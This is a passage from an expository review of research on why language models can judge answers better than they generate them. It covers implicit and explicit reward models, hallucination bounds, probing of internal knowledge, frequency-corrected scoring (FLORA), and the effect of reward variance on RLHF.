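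With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the new policy gives them about $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$. Although its implicit reward ranks answers without error, the policy would produce only about one correct answer in seven billion samples.

The same construction can produce an excellent writer if the reference model already succeeds reasonably often:

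| Reference model's chance of a correct answer | New policy's chance | Average samples per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 7 billion |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 1.1 |

A constant factor matters even less as problems get longer. If a reference model's chance of success halves with every token added to the prompt, multiplying that chance by 148 makes up for only about seven tokens. Razin and colleagues call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks at most polynomially with the prompt's length. They prove that if the reference model is not an efficient generator, a policy can become a perfect verifier without becoming an efficient generator.

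The theorem shows that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, but not that this always happens. A policy could raise the probability of correct answers by much more than verification requires. The construction also sets the probability of each whole response directly, whereas a real model learns from examples and builds responses token by token. The limit is loose when $\beta$ is small. The graph experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.01, and with a margin of 0.5 the limit would be a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why that policy found no cycles.

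### Why implicit and explicit rewards generalise differently

Implicit rewards are usually less accurate than explicit ones on chat data, and the need to generate answers does not seem to be the reason. Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too heavily on the particular tokens in a response.

Their analysis looks at how training on one pair changes the score of some other response. They assume that training leaves the model's internal states fixed and adjusts only the final layer. For an explicit reward model, the change is

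$$\Delta r = \eta \, g \, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where each $h$ is the internal state after the model reads a prompt and response, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states. If the model learns that "yes" is a good reply, the score of "certainly" will usually rise too.

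An implicit reward can move the other way, because tokens compete for probability. Making "yes" more probable can take probability from "certainly", which lowers the reward for "certainly" even though the two words mean the same thing. In a simplified case where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that the trained implicit reward scores two tokens equally if neither appeared in the training responses, so its accuracy on them is 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if its internal states separate good replies from bad ones.

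The researchers tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, using "yes" or "sure", and four that disagreed, using "no" or "never". After training, both kinds of reward ranked these replies perfectly. When the researchers substituted replies such as "certainly" and "nope", the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made them rank the wrong paraphrases higher. But there were only two paraphrases on each side, so a few tokens could have decided the result.

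In a more realistic experiment, researchers trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the test responses, and also tested the models on mathematics and code.

| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
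| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit reward models on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but rewording the responses did not widen the gap. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between six and seven percentage points, and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit rewards'. Razin and colleagues reply that new test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, so the original test exposes the same weakness. That is plausible, but it makes the UltraFeedback results weaker evidence for their explanation than the results on short replies.

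Training on mathematics gave a clearer result. After 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of reward scored 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. The researchers treat RewardBench's mathematics problems as a change of wording within the same subject. On these, explicit rewards scored 98.8% and implicit rewards 51.5%. Implicit rewards did better on code, scoring 74.0% against 60.4%. Reliance on tokens doesn't explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better when the subject changes, and the paper leaves that question open.

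Two other differences between the methods did not explain the pattern. An explicit reward model scores the internal state at the end of a response, whereas an implicit reward also uses the states along the way and a reference model. The researchers trained an explicit version on the average of all the states, and an implicit version without the reference model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both versions behaved much like the originals.

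They also trained models to classify answers as correct or incorrect, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. These judges behaved like explicit reward models, with 71.4% accuracy on the original UltraFeedback responses and an average of 66.6% on the paraphrases and translations. Such a judge also uses a token's probability, but the token is always the same, so the response's wording affects the score only through the model's internal state.

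In *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark covering varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models of similar size averaged between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models' training data also differed, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap.

Implicit rewards remain useful because they can score the steps of an unfinished answer without anyone labelling each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that developers apply the score to partial answers, even though training fits it to whether the whole answer is correct. A score that can identify correct finished answers may therefore be a poor guide to the next step, which a model has to get right each time to write a correct answer.

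### When checking takes less computation

Finding a Hamiltonian cycle seems to take far more computation than checking one. To check an ordering of $n$ points, a program looks up $n$ links. To find a cycle by brute force, it might have to try $(n-1)!/2$ circuits, which is 181,440 for 10 points and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for 20. Better methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time.

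P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time program can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every graph that has one. As of December 2026, nobody had proved that P and NP are different.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, can no longer support the claim that finding is harder than checking, because an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that satisfiability, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial, as with a running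 time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$.

The new algorithm does not make these problems easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

Complexity theory also does little to explain Pythia's failure in the graph experiment. It describes how worst-case difficulty grows as problems get larger, but an ordinary laptop can try every circuit through ten points almost instantly. Pythia failed because it had not learned a method for finding cycles. To explain that, we need to know what makes one skill easier to learn than another.

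### When a judge is easier to learn

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, argue that a model that judges responses can be simpler than one that writes them, and so can be learned from fewer examples. In their maze example, a model that judges routes needs to learn that a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats any that doesn't, while a model that finds its own route needs to learn which direction to take from every square.

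Their argument began with the puzzle of why RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, often works better in practice than DPO. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the two should produce the same policy, and a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learns from.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text, using one set of human preferences to train both a DPO policy and an explicit reward model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. This improved the summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, even when they started from the policy already trained with DPO, and it required no new human judgments. The win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points above that of ordinary DPO when they varied the amount of preference data.

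Swamy and colleagues think the reward model finds a relatively simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that do well under a simple rule, whereas DPO searches a much larger set. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy could pick the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

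If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. They tested this in two ways. In the first, they asked for two-word summaries, which take almost no planning, and the extra training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human-written summary also appear, in order, in the model's. A judge has to know the human summary to apply this score, and a model that knew the summary could copy it. Training with the reward model brought no improvement on this test. An extra pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so the policy could still improve.

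Both results fit the prediction, although two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement for other reasons. The experiments cover only one task and one family of small models. If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish with enough preference data, but it stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning to summarise well needs far more data than they had. They describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. Researchers still dispute whether judging is easier than generating across most tasks.

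Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to implicit rewards. When a policy assigns probabilities to the next token, it has to account for everything that could follow, so they conclude that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to write. In their experiments, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones.

In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although writing a correct answer to the task appears much harder than judging one. This is evidence against the idea that the gap in difficulty explains the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward. Razin and colleagues reject that idea, but they accept that the gap may help explain why RLHF policies often write better than DPO policies.

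Their experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how many examples each kind of reward needs, and both kinds were nearly perfect after 1,000 examples. Repeating the experiment with 50, 100 or 200 pairs would test the claim more directly.

### How mistakes in judging lead to mistakes in writing

Razin and colleagues' theorem shows that a model can judge answers perfectly and still generate very poor ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model that often fails to tell valid answers from errors must also generate many errors.

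They turn a language model into a judge by setting a threshold. If the model gives a response a probability above the threshold, the judge calls it valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. The test contains equal numbers of valid responses, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \kappa$$

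Here $V_c$ is the set of valid responses to a prompt $c$ and $E_c$ is the set of plausible errors. The threshold is one divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The last term, $\kappa$, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model writes responses above the threshold and how often such responses occur in the training distribution.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors. It holds for any value of $\kappa$, but it is informative only if $\kappa$ is small and each prompt has many more possible errors than valid answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ should be small for a base model (one that has not yet had preference training or similar), because a model with a large $\kappa$ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

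Suppose a model answers questions about people's birthdays, and each question is equally common. It knows 80% of the birthdays and always gets those right. For the other 20%, it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364.

When the model has learned a birthday, the judge accepts the right date and rejects all the others. When it hasn't, it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. The judge therefore wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid answers and correctly rejects every error. Valid answers make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%.

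The model is perfectly calibrated in this example, so $\kappa$ is zero. The theorem implies that the model must get at least $2 \times 10\% - 1/364$, or about 19.7%, of its answers wrong. It actually gets 19.9% wrong. The model is 90% accurate when judging answers and about 80% accurate when writing them because half of the judging test consists of wrong answers, which it rejects even when it knows nothing about the person.

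The proportion of unfamiliar facts depends on the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The factor of two shrinks when there are fewer possible answers. For questions with exactly one right answer out of $C$ choices, Kalai and colleagues replace it with $2(1 - 1/C)$ and no longer need the calibration term. With two choices the factor is one, so the bound gives no reason to think writing is harder than judging.

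An older kind of language model, which predicts each word from the previous two, illustrates the two-choice case. It has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and do the same for a version that starts with "He". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model can't distinguish them. Its error rate is at least 50% for both judging and writing.

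The theorem shows that a model with a high error rate in judging must also make errors in writing, but a low error rate in judging doesn't guarantee good writing. The theorem applies to a judge based on the model's own probabilities. A prompted judge may do better, since models can recognise some facts that they fail to recall.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Suppose people in the training data always answered with a date. If the model in the birthday example said "I don't know" about the unfamiliar 20%, it would make no errors, but $\kappa$ would rise to 0.2 and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can move a model away from the probabilities in its original data. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement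 learning and less so afterwards.

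## Why does a model recognise answers that it does not produce?

When asked in words, models can recognise some facts that they fail to recall. In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues taught models facts that they could not have seen before, to study how this ability develops.

### Teaching models invented facts

The researchers invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained four families of open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. From each family they used one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

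After every pass through the data, the model was tested on what cured the disease (generation) and whether a proposed cure was correct (verification). Half of the verification score came from accepting right answers and half from rejecting wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The training data contained only statements, with no questions of either kind.

Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. At some stages of training, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. More training usually closed the gap, and closed it faster in the larger models, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes, so developers who watch only the loss would miss it.

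When the researchers asked whether Hoibalbali cured malaria, the models were about as accurate as they had been before training, so they had not simply learned to say yes to the new names.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier than generation because the model only has to choose between two words, rather than get a whole sequence right. A toy calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every possible answer has a random familiarity score, and training adds a boost to the right answer's score. The model recalls the right answer only if that answer has the highest score, but recognises it whenever its score is above a cut-off, set here at half the boost.

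| Boost, in standard deviations of the noise | Yes-or-no accuracy | Recall against 1,000 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

The same trace of a fact can be enough to recognise it and far too weak to recall it.

The calculation also fits what happened when the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost most of their ability to generate the invented answers. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off, staying higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. In the table, reducing the boost from 5 to 2 cuts recall from 95% to 12%, but yes-or-no accuracy only from 99% to 84%.

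In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models began to write the new answer and almost stopped writing the old one, but when asked, they accepted both. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both can be consistent, since a disease can have two cures, but it would be a contradiction for a fact such as who currently holds an office. In such cases, a model can write the current answer and still accept the outdated one when asked.

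### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers can't control what commercial models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used real facts that get different amounts of coverage. They tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship families of OpenAI and Google at the time, on events from 2002 to 2024. The closing values of the S&P 500 share index get a lot of coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. To make wrong answers, they changed the index values by up to 2%, the game scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main numbers in each lottery draw.

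The results broadly followed the same order as the training experiment. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither generate nor verify the answer. For better-covered facts, they could verify more than they could generate, and for the best-covered facts they did both well. The models reached that last stage for earlier years of the share index than of basketball, and they never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

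Guessing could explain most of the gap between the average generation and verification scores. A model that knows 45% of the answers would score 45% on generation, but 72.5% on verification if it guessed on the rest, because half of its guesses would be right. The last column below shows this calculation for each model.

| Model, at low reasoning effort | Generation | Verification | Verification expected from guessing on unknown facts |
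|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

In an extreme case, GPT 5.4 Nano generated no correct answers, partly because it declined many of the questions, and scored 39% on verification, which is worse than guessing. There is still a 39-point gap between its verification and generation scores.

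The model does recognise some answers that it cannot recall, although the averages hide this. On the basketball games from around 2013 described earlier, GPT 5.4 would have scored 75% on verification if it had guessed on the half it could not recall. It scored 84%. If one person proposed the right score and another proposed a wrong one, and the model's verdicts were independent, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Some of this recognition may come from partial knowledge, since a model that remembers who won can reject any score that makes the other team the winner.

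In some responses, models judged lottery numbers by guessing about the test itself. One response accepted a set of numbers from 2002, reasoning that such statements often match the dataset they come from. Another concluded that such specific numbers were probably fabricated.

Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium didn't help it recall facts, and its generation accuracy stayed at 45%. The model accepted more right answers (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%).

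The researchers also found signs that these models accept out-of-date answers. They asked which song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US chart of popular songs. The models were less likely to reject a song that held that place the week before or after than to reject a random song from the top ten.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

A model may store information that a yes-or-no question does not bring out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models trained to follow instructions. It compared the answers they generated, their replies when asked whether an answer was correct, and what a classifier could read from their internal states.

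The researchers used roughly 1,700 questions about who a person's spouse is, who makes a product, which record label a musician is on and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a language model to mark them. If the correct answer from their dataset was missing from the samples, they added it. They measured knowledge of each question by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating the share of pairs in which a score ranked the right answer higher.

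The first score was the model's probability of writing the answer, and the second was its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state after a question and an answer. The team trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions and took care to keep information about the test questions out of its training data.

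The probe ranked answers better than any of the other scores for every model and every type of question. On average, it beat the best of them by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer also worked better than using the probability that it would write that answer. The models could therefore recognise more than they were likely to write, and their internal states held more information about which answers were correct than their judgements showed.

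Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the scores differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
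| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks the right answer higher in three of these pairs. The probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe's score does so in all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every answer.

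For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. The share was 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

This limits what best-of-N can do. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. A perfect selector would have scored 44.3% on the original samples, so the probe also missed many right answers that the models wrote.

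These results depend on counting information as knowledge if a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can extract it. The model doesn't use the probe when it writes, and the network may have no ready way to use the same information. The probe might also rank some answers higher for reasons unrelated to the facts. To check this, one could add plausible wrong answers that the model had never sampled and count how often the probe ranked them first.

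### Measuring whether a model agrees with itself

Researchers first studied the mismatch between writing answers and judging them as a problem of consistency. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) reports, for example, that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

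They called a model consistent if its verdict agreed with its own answer. A model that always replied "True" would then get a perfect score, so on some tasks they also asked for wrong answers and checked that the model rejected them. On others, they had it choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. Guessing would give about 50%.

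To improve consistency, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca only on the examples where its answers and verdicts agreed. Three rounds of training raised its average consistency from 65% to 94%, with step-by-step prompting on the arithmetic tasks. The model also became more accurate on average at both writing and judging answers, without any human labels. But on a task that involved changing one number in an equation, consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 63% to 48%.

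This measure covers only answers that the model writes itself. A model used as a judge also has to assess answers it would rarely write, so *RankAlign* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) measured the correlation, across all candidate answers, between how likely the model was to write each answer and how likely it was to accept it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell in exact proportion.

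Their main method trains the model's verdicts on answers to follow the same order as its probabilities of writing them. This raised the correlation between the two by about 0.32 on average. For Gemma-2-2B, on questions about what kind of thing something is, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 with little loss of accuracy.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the same training made the model worse. The correlation on correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and correct answers ranked much lower among those it was likely to write. So a model's judgments can come to match its writing more closely by getting worse.

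Training a model's generation to match its judgements closed less of the gap than the reverse, and on a synonym task the correlation between the two fell from 0.58 to 0.47. But on questions about categories, training generation to match judgements moved correct answers much further up the model's list of likely continuations. This approach is therefore more useful when a model judges answers better than it generates them.

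Neither direction deals with answers that are correct but rare. If a model's verdict on an answer must match its probability of writing that answer, the model has to be less sure that oganesson is a noble gas than that helium is, only because people mention helium more often.

### Correcting for how often people say something

In July 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how the two scores should relate in an idealised speaker. This speaker may be unsure which answers are right, but never gives an answer it believes is wrong unless asked for a wrong one.

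Let $p_V(y)$ be the speaker's probability that answer $y$ is right. When it believes that $y$ is right, it still has to choose between $y$ and the other right answers, and it chooses $y$ with average probability $a(y)$. Asked for a right answer, it therefore gives $y$ with probability

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$$

Now ask for a wrong answer. The speaker can give $y$ only if it believes that $y$ is wrong, and then it chooses $y$ with some average probability $b(y)$:

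$$p_{G'}(y) = [1 - p_V(y)]\,b(y)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \times \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

If a common phrase appears equally often in right and wrong answers, $a(y)$ and $b(y)$ are equal and the last fraction is one. The odds that an answer is right then equal its probability as a right answer divided by its probability as a wrong one.

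Suppose the speaker is 95% sure that both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are right, but uses the common phrase a hundred times as often:

| | "Heart attack" | "Myocardial infarction" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing it if right, $a$ | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Probability when asked for a right answer | 0.76 | 0.0076 |
| Chance of choosing it if wrong, $b$ | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Probability when asked for a wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
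| First probability divided by second | 19 | 19 |

Both ratios equal 0.95/0.05, the odds that the answer is right. The difference in frequency has cancelled out.

The correction ranks answers to the same question properly as long as $b(y)/a(y)$ is the same for each answer, even if it does not equal one. Rodriguez and colleagues say that this fraction is very hard to estimate even in simple examples, so the assumption remains largely untested. Language models also differ from the idealised speaker because they sometimes write answers that they would judge to be wrong, and developers rarely train them to give wrong answers on request. As an alternative that needs less computation, the researchers divide by the probability that the model gives the response without any prompt.

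### Training with the correction

Their training method, FLORA, takes two responses to the same prompt and asks the model to judge each one. It then trains the model to give the response it judged better, $y^+$, a higher corrected score than the other, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\ln \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \ln p_G(y) - \ln p_{G'}(y)$$

The version that needs less computation replaces $p_{G'}$ with the probability without a prompt. The loss resembles DPO's but uses the frequency correction instead of the reference model. Because the loss compares only corrected scores, rare right answers don't have to become as probable as common ones. Two more terms use labelled responses to make correct responses more probable and to train the model to judge responses correctly. The researchers leave out pairs that the model judges to be nearly equal or where its judgement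 conflicts with a known label.

FLORA was tested on instructions with checkable requirements, Python programming problems, and questions about which things belong to a category. The table shows how often a corrected score ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Before training | RankAlign | FLORA, unprompted correction | FLORA, wrong-answer correction |
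|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b-it | 78.2% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 60.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Code, Gemma-4-31b-it | 72.9% | 86.9% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Code, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.2% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

The better version of FLORA clearly beat RankAlign in three of the six rows and was about level on categories. The models' own verdicts became more accurate on instructions and code but changed little on categories. Leaving the correction out of training, while still using it in the test, lowered the best Gemma results by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The wrong-answer correction made rankings worse on instructions, perhaps because the models are poor at writing a deliberately wrong email or poem.

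The results on code are harder to interpret. To create correct but unusual answers, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters. A trained model could therefore rank programs well by preferring capital letters, without getting any better at recognising working code. This could explain why ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled programs did best for Qwen, at 94.1%.

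These tests use fixed lists of responses. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves the answer a model gives when it takes the most probable token at each step. FLORA may improve the order of unlikely answers without changing the answers users see.

### When two scores fail on different programs

Even after correcting for frequency, a model's probability of writing an answer can differ from its judgement of that answer, because the two can respond to different features. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems. Models prompted to act as judges, especially larger ones, did well on programs that language models had written, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with a tiny change. Log-probability did worse on the model-written programs but was consistently higher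 for the original solution than for the altered copy.

A likely reason is that a small error, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", leaves most of a program looking right but makes one token less expected, which directly lowers the log-probability. When programs solve a problem in different ways, though, their variable names, length and style also affect the log-probability and can outweigh an error. The original solutions may also have appeared in the models' training data, which would give any altered copy a lower log-probability than the original.

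Judges can catch small errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judges reliably distinguished broken programs from programs whose edits had not changed their behaviour. Changes that broke a program lowered its judged probability of being correct by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, while harmless edits lowered it by less than 0.1. The subtlest error, an integer type too small for large numbers, lowered Gemini's scores by 0.22 and the other judges' scores by 0.40 to 0.45.

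### How much of the gap is only frequency?

The FLORA experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from frequency, because they include each model's rankings before any extra training. The table shows the instruction-following result described earlier and the results for the other two tasks, using the better of the two corrections for each.

| Task and model | Raw probability | Corrected probability | Model's own verdicts |
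|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b-it | 57.5% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Code, Gemma-4-31b-it | 65.7% | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | 66.9% | 81.2% | 94.9% |

On instructions, the correction removes the whole difference between the model's probabilities and its verdicts, compared with about half on categories and less than a third on code. These shares are probably somewhat too high because they use whichever correction worked better on each task. The remaining difference could come from both real failures and flaws in the correction.

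But the correction can hide a real failure. If a model gives a higher probability to a wrong answer because its wording is common, the corrected scores may rank the right answer first while the model still generates the wrong one. Finding out whether users get right answers requires adding up the probabilities of all the right answers, in any wording, or estimating the total by sampling.

The speaker in the heart attack example has almost no problem by this test. It produces "myocardial infarction" less than 1% of the time, but "heart attack" is also right, and the two make up about 77% of its answers. On the Volvo question, Gemma gives a similar share, 76%, to the wrong answer, "BMW". The 7.2% of questions in Gekhman and colleagues' strict count are failures of the same kind as Gemma's, because the researchers accepted other wordings of the right answer and still found none in 1,000 samples.

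## Does a more accurate reward model train a better writer?

In RLHF, the reward model affects the policy's writing only through the scores it gives during training. Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, and it seems natural to expect the most accurate one to train the best policy.

In 2024, several teams questioned whether a more accurate reward model trains a better writer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from that year in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality. Later work has found several reasons, the most basic being that training depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

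### Why the distance between scores matters

RLHF usually trains the policy with a policy gradient method, which makes many small updates, each in the direction that raises the average score of the policy's responses. Suppose the policy can write only two responses, A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, and training adjusts a single number $\theta$, the log-odds of A. The gradient of the average score is

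$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B\big] = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

When the two responses are equally likely, the gradient is a quarter of the difference between their scores. If one reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the gradient is 0.25. If another gives A 0.51 and B 0.50, the gradient is 0.0025. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the policy learns 100 times more slowly with the second. If raising A's probability from 50% to 90% takes 1,000 small updates with the first model, it takes about 100,000 with the second.

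The gradient also depends on how often the policy writes each response. If it writes A once in a thousand attempts, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, so even a score difference of 1 produces a small gradient.

Reward variance depends on both factors. It measures how widely the scores spread over the responses the policy is likely to write to a given prompt, and equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. In the two-response case, it is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)^2$.

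*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance. Other things being equal, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum ten times longer. The result holds for both the reward model's scores and the true reward, which represents what people actually want.

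They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be far worse for training than one that ranks nearly every pair of responses incorrectly. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives almost identical scores to the ones the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy quickly learns to write the good response, provided the policy already writes it reasonably often.

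A reward model that singles out one good response is nearly useless for training a policy that almost never writes that response. Another reward model that singles out a different good response might work well for the same policy, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

The proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. The comparisons between reward models also assume that training can adjust each response's probability separately.

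### A perfect reward model that trains a policy slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, which they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences, so "true reward" in these experiments means ArmoRM's score.

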